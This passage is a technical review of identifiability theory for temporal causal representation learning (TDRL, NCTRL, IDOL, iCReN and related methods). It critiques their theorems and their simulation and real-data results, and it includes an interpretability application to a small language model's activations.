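If the recording does have labelled regimes, TDRL can use them together with the past. In Theorem 2 the transition itself may change between regimes, which LEAP's theorem did not allow. Writing $q_i'$ and $q_i''$ for the first and second derivatives with respect to $z_{it}$, the vectors become longer:

$$\mathring s_i=\big(\mathring v_i(u_1),\dots,\mathring v_i(u_m),\ q_i''(u_2)-q_i''(u_1),\dots,q_i''(u_m)-q_i''(u_{m-1})\big),$$

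$$s_i=\big(v_i(u_1),\dots,v_i(u_m),\ q_i'(u_2)-q_i'(u_1),\dots,q_i'(u_m)-q_i'(u_{m-1})\big).$$

The latent variables are identifiable if these $2n$ vectors are linearly independent as functions of the previous state. The proof is the same as before, except that it both differentiates with respect to the past and takes differences between regimes. The published statement pairs the differences in $q_i'$ with $\mathring v_i$ and those in $q_i''$ with $v_i$, but the proof requires the pairing above. *Temporally Disentangled Representation Learning under Unknown Nonstationarity* (Song, Yao and colleagues, 2023) and *Causal Temporal Representation Learning with Nonstationary Sparse Transition* (2024) repeat the slip.

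LEAP's condition uses only the differences at the end of each vector. If those are linearly independent, adding entries cannot make the vectors dependent, so every process that satisfies LEAP's condition satisfies this one. The converse is false, because a single regime that meets the condition of Theorem 1 is enough here, whatever happens in the others. Changing the transition does not help if the noise is additive and normal and keeps the same variances. The predictions change, but every $\mathring s_i$ stays at zero, so the rotation fits every regime.

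In many recordings some things change and others don't. Yao and colleagues therefore divide the latent variables into three blocks:

- Variables with fixed dynamics follow the same transition in every regime.
- Variables with changing dynamics follow a transition that also depends on a few numbers specific to the regime, called a change factor. Gravity is an example.
- Variables for observation style, such as the overall look of a video, depend on a change factor and fresh noise but not on the past.

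The variables in the style block do not depend on past latent variables, so identifying them relies entirely on differences between regimes, as in earlier nonlinear ICA. This method needs at least three regimes to identify one style variable. The mixing function is the same in every regime, since a change of style is a change in the latent variables that encode it.

Corollary 3 combines the blocks and, as worded, requires each block to satisfy its own theorem. Its proof also requires linear independence across all the variables together. Suppose a fixed variable and a changing variable have normal noise with the same past-dependent variance. Each can meet the condition for its own block, but a rotation that mixes the two keeps their noise independent in every regime.

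Yao and colleagues describe all this as recovery under "unknown distribution shifts". "Unknown" refers to how the distribution changes from one regime to the next, not to the regime labels, which the model receives for every stretch of data. The model learns these changes by turning each label into a change factor. A year later, Song and colleagues took up the separate problem of finding the regimes without labels.

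### The experiments

TDRL uses a variational autoencoder with a noise-recovering prior, as LEAP does. The simulations have eight latent variables, or nine when a style variable is included, with influences from up to two steps back and a random three-layer network as the mixing function. The "fixed" data set has 100,000 points, and the "changing" one has 20 segments of 7,500 samples. The scores are MCCs averaged over three random seeds:

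| Method | Fixed dynamics | Changing dynamics | All three blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| TDRL | 0.954 | 0.958 | 0.993 |
| LEAP | not applicable | 0.726 | 0.657 |
| Kalman VAE | 0.832 | 0.711 | 0.632 |
| SlowVAE | 0.411 | 0.511 | 0.406 |
| β-VAE | 0.353 | 0.523 | 0.433 |

The Kalman VAE models hidden states over time, while β-VAE ignores time. LEAP's scores varied a good deal between seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.187 on the changing data.

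Yao and colleagues generated these data to satisfy their theorems, so the scores can test the estimator but not whether real processes meet the theorems' conditions. But taken literally, the supplement describes data that do not meet those conditions. In the fixed data, all the noise terms are normal with the same standard deviation, and each is multiplied by the average of the lagged latent variables. Their variances therefore rise and fall together, which is the one pattern of past-dependent variance that still allows a rotation of the latent variables to fit equally well. In the changing data, the noise is additive and normal, and only the transition function differs from segment to segment, so a rotation would again fit every segment equally well. If the code matches the description, the theorems do not explain the scores of 0.954 and 0.958, and the model found the right axes because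 of something else in the networks or the training.

The MCC can also mislead when the true variables are correlated, as variables that influence one another usually are. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (2026) reports that such correlation can push the MCC as high as 0.97 when a method has not identified the true variables. For example, if two true variables of equal variance have correlation 0.9, the mixtures $2z_1+z_2$ and $z_1+2z_2$ get an MCC of 0.989. Correlation alone cannot explain TDRL's score in its simulations, because β-VAE scored only 0.353 on the same fixed data, but it makes a score like 0.95 weaker evidence that a method has separated the variables.

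The video test uses a simulated cart with a pole balanced on it, whose true state variables are the cart's position and the pole's angle. Six values of gravity, from 5 to 30 in steps of 5, and two actions, pushing left or right, give 12 labelled segments. TDRL recovered both variables with a high MCC and did better than the other methods, and varying one learned variable at a time moved the cart or tilted the pole. This is better evidence than LEAP had for its nonlinear theorem, since the physics is nonlinear and the true variables are known. However, the model had eight latent variables to match against the two true ones. The theorem assumes equal numbers, and having more latent variables to choose from makes a good match easier to find. Yao and colleagues always set the number of latent variables higher than the true number because they found that restricting it hurts reconstruction.

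Recovering the latent variables is also different from learning their transition function well enough to forecast. *Identifying latent state transition in non-linear dynamical systems* (2024) tried recovering the latent variables with a method of this kind and then fitting a transition function to them, but the resulting predictions of future behaviour were poor.

The team tested TDRL on 11 recordings of one person walking in different styles, with 62 measurements of the body at each time step, and treated each recording as a regime. The learned change factors put similar walking styles close together, and three latent variables explained most of the variation. These looked like pitch, yaw and roll, with pitch and roll linked and yaw independent. As in LEAP's motion-capture test, there is no ground truth, so the interpretation that pitch and roll are linked depends on whether the variables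 were named correctly.

### Can one test the assumptions?

Yao and colleagues write that their assumptions are "generally testable" and that a user can see when violations make the results unreliable. This is partly right, since a user can check whether the noise terms that the model computes are independent of one another and of the past. If no fitted model passes this check, at least one assumption is false.

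The variability condition involves derivatives of the true log densities, which are unknown, but given a perfect fit, one could check it on the fitted model instead. If the learned variables satisfy the condition and the true ones are independent given the past, exchanging their roles in the proof shows that the two sets match. In practice, this requires estimating third derivatives of a learned density. *TRACE* (2026) calls the condition abstract and, for a narrower class of processes, replaces it with a concrete check that certain matrices describing the mechanisms differ in linearly independent ways.

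What remains is the assumption that the true variables are independent given the past, and here the claim of testability breaks down. *I Act Therefore I Am* (2026), which relies on closely related assumptions, concedes that verifying them directly is inherently hard because the latent process is unobserved. The trouble is worse than a lack of data. Suppose the first ball pushes the second within a single time step:

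$$z_{1t}=m_1(z_{t-1})+\epsilon_{1t},\qquad z_{2t}=m_2(z_{t-1})+0.5\,z_{1t}+\epsilon_{2t}.$$

This violates the assumption that variables have no effect on each other within the same time step, which Yao and colleagues call the basic limitation of their work. We can replace the second variable with $\tilde z_{2t}=z_{2t}-0.5\,z_{1t}$. Given the past, $z_{1t}$ and $\tilde z_{2t}$ are independent, and a slightly different mixing function turns them into exactly the same frames. A model that uses them fits perfectly, its noise terms pass every test of independence, and it can satisfy the variability condition, but its second variable is still a blend of the two balls' positions.

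## Unlabelled regimes, same-step effects and tests on real data (2023–2026)

### Regimes without labels

When the dynamics change, TDRL needs a label for every stretch of data, which for video usually means paying people to annotate it. Song and colleagues developed a method called NCTRL that doesn't need these labels. Their example is a video of a mouse that runs about in some stretches and lies still in others. They treat the regime $c_t$ as a hidden variable and assume that it follows a Markov chain, with fixed probabilities of moving from one regime to another at each step. Each latent variable then depends on earlier latent variables, the current regime and fresh noise. HMNLICA, which Hermanni Hälvä and Hyvärinen published in 2020, also used a hidden Markov chain but did not let the latent variables influence one another.

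The proof first recovers the regimes, which is possible because they persist, and then the latent variables. Suppose the ball makes a large move in 20% of calm steps and 80% of windy ones, and calm and wind are equally common. Write 1 for a large move and 0 for a small one. If a coin toss decided the weather at every step, each step would independently be a 1 with probability 0.5, and no one could tell from a recording that there were two regimes. If each regime carries on to the next step with probability 0.9, the ones cluster. Their covariance is 0.072 between neighbouring steps and 0.0576 between steps two apart. The ratio of the second to the first is 0.8, which gives the 0.9 probability of persistence, since $2\times0.9-1=0.8$. The size of the covariances then gives the 20% and the 80%, leaving only the names of the regimes arbitrary.

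Song and colleagues do the same with whole distributions by extending a theorem of Gassiat and colleagues on hidden Markov models. The recording determines the table of switching probabilities and, for each regime, the distribution of the next frame given the previous one. They then apply a linear-independence condition to these distributions, like the one TDRL uses for labelled regimes. This argument compares distributions, so it doesn't require knowing which regime a particular frame belongs to.

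The Markov chain is a strong assumption because it lets the chance of a switch depend only on the current regime. A ball whose motion changes when it reaches a wall violates this assumption, since its position triggers the switch. CtrlNS, published in 2024 by much the same team, instead assumes that transitions are sparse, meaning that few latent variables influence one another.

Two other methods relax the requirement that a single frame determine the latent state. CaRiNG (Guangyi Chen and colleagues, 2024) allows mixing that loses information, as when the ball rolls behind a wall, and uses neighbouring frames to recover it. *Towards Identifiability of Hierarchical Temporal Causal Representation Learning* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2025) introduces CHiLD for latent variables in layers, such as seasonal, monthly and daily influences on the weather. Only the lowest layer produces the data directly.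 The paper's theorem for $L$ layers uses $2L+1$ adjacent observations, so it uses seven for three layers.

### Same-step effects and the sparsity condition

If a camera takes one frame per second and a spring passes on a push in a tenth of a second, the push appears as an influence within a single time step. TDRL assumes that there are no such effects. Two earlier methods allow them but need extra information. G-CaRL needs measurements already grouped by the latent variables they reflect, and iCITRIS needs interventions with known targets. *On the Identification of Temporally Causal Representation with Instantaneous Dependence* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2024) proposes IDOL, which instead assumes that the latent variables have few influences on one another.

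The theory represents the latent variables as a Markov network, which has links rather than causal arrows. Two latent variables are linked if they remain dependent once the past and all the other latent variables are known. An arrow between two variables creates a link, and so does a shared effect. For example, if the pushes on a ball from the left and the right are independent, learning how the ball moved makes them dependent.

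IDOL's proof begins like TDRL's. Let $q$ be the log density of the present state given the past, and take two learned variables, $\hat z_j$ and $\hat z_k$, that have no link. The mixed derivative of the learned log density with respect to them is zero, which in terms of the true variables gives

$$0=\sum_i\left(\frac{\partial^2 q}{\partial z_i^2}\,a_i+\frac{\partial q}{\partial z_i}\,b_i\right)+\sum_{\text{links }(i,l)}\frac{\partial^2 q}{\partial z_i\,\partial z_l}\,d_{il}+c,$$

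$$d_{il}=\frac{\partial z_i}{\partial\hat z_j}\frac{\partial z_l}{\partial\hat z_k}+\frac{\partial z_l}{\partial\hat z_j}\frac{\partial z_i}{\partial\hat z_k}.$$

The quantities $a_i$, $b_i$ and $c$ are the same as before. The second sum is new, because $q$ no longer splits into one term per variable. Differentiating with respect to the past removes $c$. With $n$ variables and $E$ links, $2n+E$ unknowns remain, and sufficient variability now means that different pasts supply that many linearly independent equations. Every unknown is then zero. The two terms of $d_{il}$ sum to zero and their product is $a_ia_l=0$, so each term is zero as well. Two facts follow for any pair of learned variables without a link:

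- No true variable depends on both of them.
- If two true variables have a link, one cannot depend on $\hat z_j$ while the other depends on $\hat z_k$.

Because the map $h$ is invertible, each true variable can be paired with a distinct learned variable on which it depends. By the second fact, if two true variables have a link, their learned partners must have one too. The learned network therefore has at least as many links as the true one. Choosing the sparsest model, the one with the fewest links, makes the two networks match.

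A true variable $z_i$ might still depend on the partner of another variable $z_j$ as well as its own. The first fact rules this out if $z_i$ and $z_j$ are not linked. The second rules it out if $z_i$ has another neighbour that is not linked to $z_j$. Mixing is therefore possible only if $z_j$ is linked to $z_i$ and to every other neighbour of $z_i$. Li and colleagues call such a variable an intimate neighbour of $z_i$, and their main condition is that no variable has one.

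In the chain $z_1\to z_2\to z_3$, where all influences act within one time step, the network links are $z_1$–$z_2$ and $z_2$–$z_3$. The middle variable has no intimate neighbour, because its two neighbours are not linked to each other. But $z_2$ is an intimate neighbour of $z_1$, because $z_1$ has no other neighbours that $z_2$ would need to be linked to. Replacing $z_1$ with the blend $z_1+0.5z_2$ therefore leaves the network unchanged, since the blend, like $z_1$, is independent of $z_3$ once $z_2$ is known.

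Suppose that the previous value of $z_1$ affects only the present $z_1$. That past value is then linked to $z_1$ but not to $z_2$, so $z_2$ is no longer an intimate neighbour of $z_1$. The blend would need an extra link between its own past and the present $z_2$, and the preference for fewer links excludes it. The past value of $z_3$ does not separate $z_3$ from $z_2$ in the same way, because that past value and $z_2$ both affect the present $z_3$, and this shared effect links them. The next value of $z_3$ does separate the two if $z_3$ affects it and $z_2$ does not affect it directly.

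IDOL's theorem has a gap for such windows of several time steps. It requires the states just before the window to change the log density in enough independent ways for every variable inside it. This is impossible if influences reach back only one step. Once the first state in the window is known, earlier states carry no information about the later states in it, so the required derivatives are zero. The condition as printed therefore does not cover a one-step process that needs a window, such as this chain.

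Recovering links is weaker than recovering arrows, because graphs with different arrows can have the same links. For example, $z_1\to z_2\to z_3$, $z_1\leftarrow z_2\leftarrow z_3$ and $z_1\leftarrow z_2\to z_3$ all have the same links. Arrows between time steps must point forward in time. To recover the arrows within a step, Li and colleagues require that linked variables not have exactly the same past causes. In the example, the direction between $z_1$ and $z_2$ can be found from the past value of $z_1$, with the rest of the past held fixed. If $z_1$ causes $z_2$, that past value and $z_2$ are dependent, but become independent once $z_1$ is known. If $z_2$ causes $z_1$, they are independent, but become dependent once $z_1$ is known.

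### How well IDOL does in simulation

IDOL uses a variational autoencoder with a noise-recovering prior, like TDRL, and adds a penalty on how strongly each recovered noise term depends on past and same-step variables. The penalty discourages arrows, which is an indirect way to reduce the number of links. These are the MCCs on four of the six simulated data sets, averaged over three random seeds:

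| Data set | Latent variables | IDOL | TDRL | G-CaRL | iCITRIS | β-VAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0.9645 | 0.9416 | 0.9059 | 0.8219 | 0.8485 |
| B | 5 | 0.9142 | 0.8727 | 0.6248 | 0.4120 | 0.4113 |
| C | 8 | 0.9801 | 0.9001 | 0.5850 | 0.4234 | 0.4093 |
| F | 16 | 0.9747 | 0.5899 | 0.5225 | out of memory | 0.4321 |

Data set A hardly separates the methods. TDRL scores within 0.03 of IDOL, although TDRL's assumptions are false there, and even β-VAE, which ignores time, scores 0.85. The gap at 16 latent variables is much better evidence that the methods differ. IDOL scored 0.9766 on data set D, which has no same-step effects, and 0.7869 on data set E, whose dense influences violate the sparsity assumption.

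The comparison with G-CaRL and iCITRIS is unfair to both. Li and colleagues gave G-CaRL random groupings and iCITRIS random interventions, so neither had the information it relies on. The scores show that IDOL can work without that information, but not how it compares with either method when the information is available.

### Combining same-step effects with changing noise

Yamada, Morioka and Kawahara, who work outside Zhang's group, propose a method called iCReN in *Causal Representation Learning with Instantaneous and Lagged Relations via Nonstationarity* (2026). It adds same-step effects to LEAP's setting, in which the noise changes with an observed label and the transition stays fixed. The label can also be a continuous quantity such as time. The variability condition again requires $2n+E$ independent vectors, but these can come from any combination of regimes and pasts. A separate condition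 on links between time steps handles intimate neighbours and avoids the gap in IDOL's treatment of windows.

The gain is clearest for additive normal noise. Take again the ball that pushes another within a time step:

$$z_{1t}=m_1(z_{t-1})+\epsilon_{1t},\qquad z_{2t}=m_2(z_{t-1})+k\,z_{1t}+\epsilon_{2t}.$$

The second ball affects nothing else within the step, so the curvature of the log density in $z_{2t}$ is $-1/\sigma_2^2$, where $\sigma_2^2$ is the variance of $\epsilon_{2t}$. If that variance is fixed, the curvature is the same regardless of the past, and IDOL's condition fails. It fails for every process with additive normal noise of fixed variance, because without causal loops at least one variable affects nothing else within the step. If the variance changes between regimes, the curvature changes too, and iCReN's variability condition can hold, provided the strength of the push, $k$,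 also depends on the past, as it would if the spring stiffened when stretched.

Both methods fail when the same-step effect has a constant strength $k$, whatever the noise distribution. With $k=0.5$, for example, $\epsilon_{2t} = (z_{2t}-0.5z_{1t}) - m_2$, where the bracketed term involves only the present and $m_2$ involves only the past. Yamada and colleagues prove that when every noise term splits in this way, at most $2n$ of the required $2n+E$ vectors can be independent. This result covers every linear transition with same-step effects.

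The failure is more than a weakness of the proof. As with TDRL, replacing $z_{2t}$ with $\tilde z_{2t}=z_{2t}-0.5z_{1t}$ removes the same-step effect without changing the frames. If each ball otherwise depends only on its own past, with coefficient 0.5, then

$$\tilde z_{2t}=0.5\,\tilde z_{2,t-1}+0.25\,z_{1,t-1}+\epsilon_{2t}.$$

The true and the false description both have three arrows, so a preference for sparse models cannot pick out the true one.

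In simulations with five latent variables, 256 labelled environments and normal noise, the version of iCReN for discrete labels had an MCC of 0.951. IDOL scored 0.468 and LEAP 0.373, no better than β-VAE at 0.482. Yamada and colleagues designed these data around changing noise, while Li and colleagues designed theirs around sparse processes, and each team's method scored highest on its own data. IDOL's drop from above 0.9 to below 0.5 suggests that its scores depend heavily on how the data were generated. The mixing function may explain part of the drop, since a shallower one raised every method's score, especially IDOL's and LEAP's.

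### Forecasts from real recordings

The IDOL and iCReN teams don't know the true latent variables in their real recordings, so they test how well their models forecast. On two human motion datasets, IDOL predicted most motions more accurately than TDRL and six general forecasting models. iCReN had the lowest errors in predicting how people walk on a treadmill at a speed not included in its training data. Its average error 0.48 seconds ahead was 42.1 mm, compared with 43.4 mm for β-VAE and 44.1 mm for IDOL.

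Better forecasts are weak evidence of better recovery of the latent variables. When Yamada and colleagues forecast humidity in eight regions, iCReN gave the best forecasts in five, but β-VAE, which has no identifiability guarantee, gave the best in two.

### Features inside a language model

Song, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation*, apply the theory to a language model's activations, the numbers it computes internally for each word or word fragment. Researchers often break these activations into interpretable features with a sparse autoencoder, which represents each activation using only a few of them. A standard sparse autoencoder does not model how features influence one another. Song and colleagues add influences between features at the same position in the text and from up to 20 positions back.

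The linear method assumes that activations are a linear mixture of features and that features influence each other linearly. The researchers acknowledge that language models are nonlinear, but this simplification reduces computation enough to make the method practical. IDOL ran out of memory above 200 dimensions, whereas the linear method reached 1,024 in simulations, with an MCC of about 0.9.

The simplification also undermines the guarantee, which Song and colleagues derive by adding linearity to IDOL's theorem. Linear transitions with same-step effects are among the cases that cannot meet that theorem's variability condition. For linear mixing and non-normal noise, Zhang and Hyvärinen's 2011 theorem guarantees at best the recovery of a version of the variables with the same-step effects absorbed. Any same-step effects that the method reports therefore depend on its sparsity penalty. Most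 of the examples also use 3,072 features for activations of 768 numbers, so the mixing is not invertible, although the theory requires it to be.

The team trained the method on 50 million tokens of text processed by Pythia-160m, a small open language model. To test it, they chose texts with a known pattern, such as American court decisions in which "appeals" tends to precede "affirmed". They scored how far the coefficient for the strongest matching pair of features stood out, in standard deviations of all the coefficients:

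| Text | Sparse autoencoder plus regression | Song and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|
| Legal | 0.54 | 19.95 |
| XML | 0.94 | 8.63 |
| Email | 0.74 | 2.66 |

The score probably favours their method, because a sparsity penalty pushes most coefficients towards zero, which shrinks the standard deviation. On SAEBench, a standard set of tests for sparse autoencoders, the features performed about as well as those of existing methods, as the team expected.

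The link from "appeals" to "affirmed" may not reflect a mechanism inside the model, even though it is easy to interpret. Pythia was processing existing documents that already contained both words, so the "affirmed" feature could become active because the word appears, whether or not the "appeals" feature had been active. Testing whether one feature affects the other would require an intervention, such as suppressing the "appeals" feature and measuring the "affirmed" feature.

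### A physical test with known causes

In *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025) built a test on real data in which the hidden causes are known. A coloured light shines through two rotating polarizers onto a camera. The team sets the brightness of the red, green and blue light and the angles of the two polarizers, and a method must recover these five settings from images and, in some tests, sensor readings. Colour affects the pixels almost linearly, and the polarizers dim the light by a factor that depends on $\cos^2(\theta_1-\theta_2)$, where $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are their angles. Reflections from the polarizer frames reveal each angle separately, and a network trained with the correct settings can recover all five from the images.

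Gamella and colleagues chose the settings and how they influence one another, so the experiment tests assumptions about the mixing function, not about causal processes in nature. They also ran each method on images from a noise-free simulator to separate the effects of real optics from other problems.

They tested three methods, and none recovered the settings consistently:

- Contrastive CRL learns from interventions on each cause. Its MCC was 0.891 on simulated images and 0.285 on real ones. Gamella and colleagues attribute the drop to noise from the flickering light and the camera.
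- Multiview CRL combines different kinds of measurement of the same causes. It recovered the colours but not the polarizer angles, even when it also received almost exact readings of those angles.
- CITRIS learns from time series with known intervention targets. Its recovered variables explained on average only 9% of the variation in the matching settings on real data and 12% on simulated data.

The last two methods did about as badly without real-world noise, so noisy optics cannot be the main explanation for their poor results. The team first checked its code on the kinds of data used in the original papers, and it searched over training settings, but it could not rule out that a different network or more data would have helped.

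None of the three methods comes from Zhang's group. Gamella and colleagues chose CITRIS to represent time-series methods because its code was public and well documented, and they only cite LEAP and TDRL. The CITRIS results do not apply to LEAP and TDRL, which use no intervention targets and are trained differently. But LEAP, TDRL, NCTRL and IDOL assume that the latent variables determine each frame exactly, which is false for this camera. CHiLD's model allows noise in the mixing.
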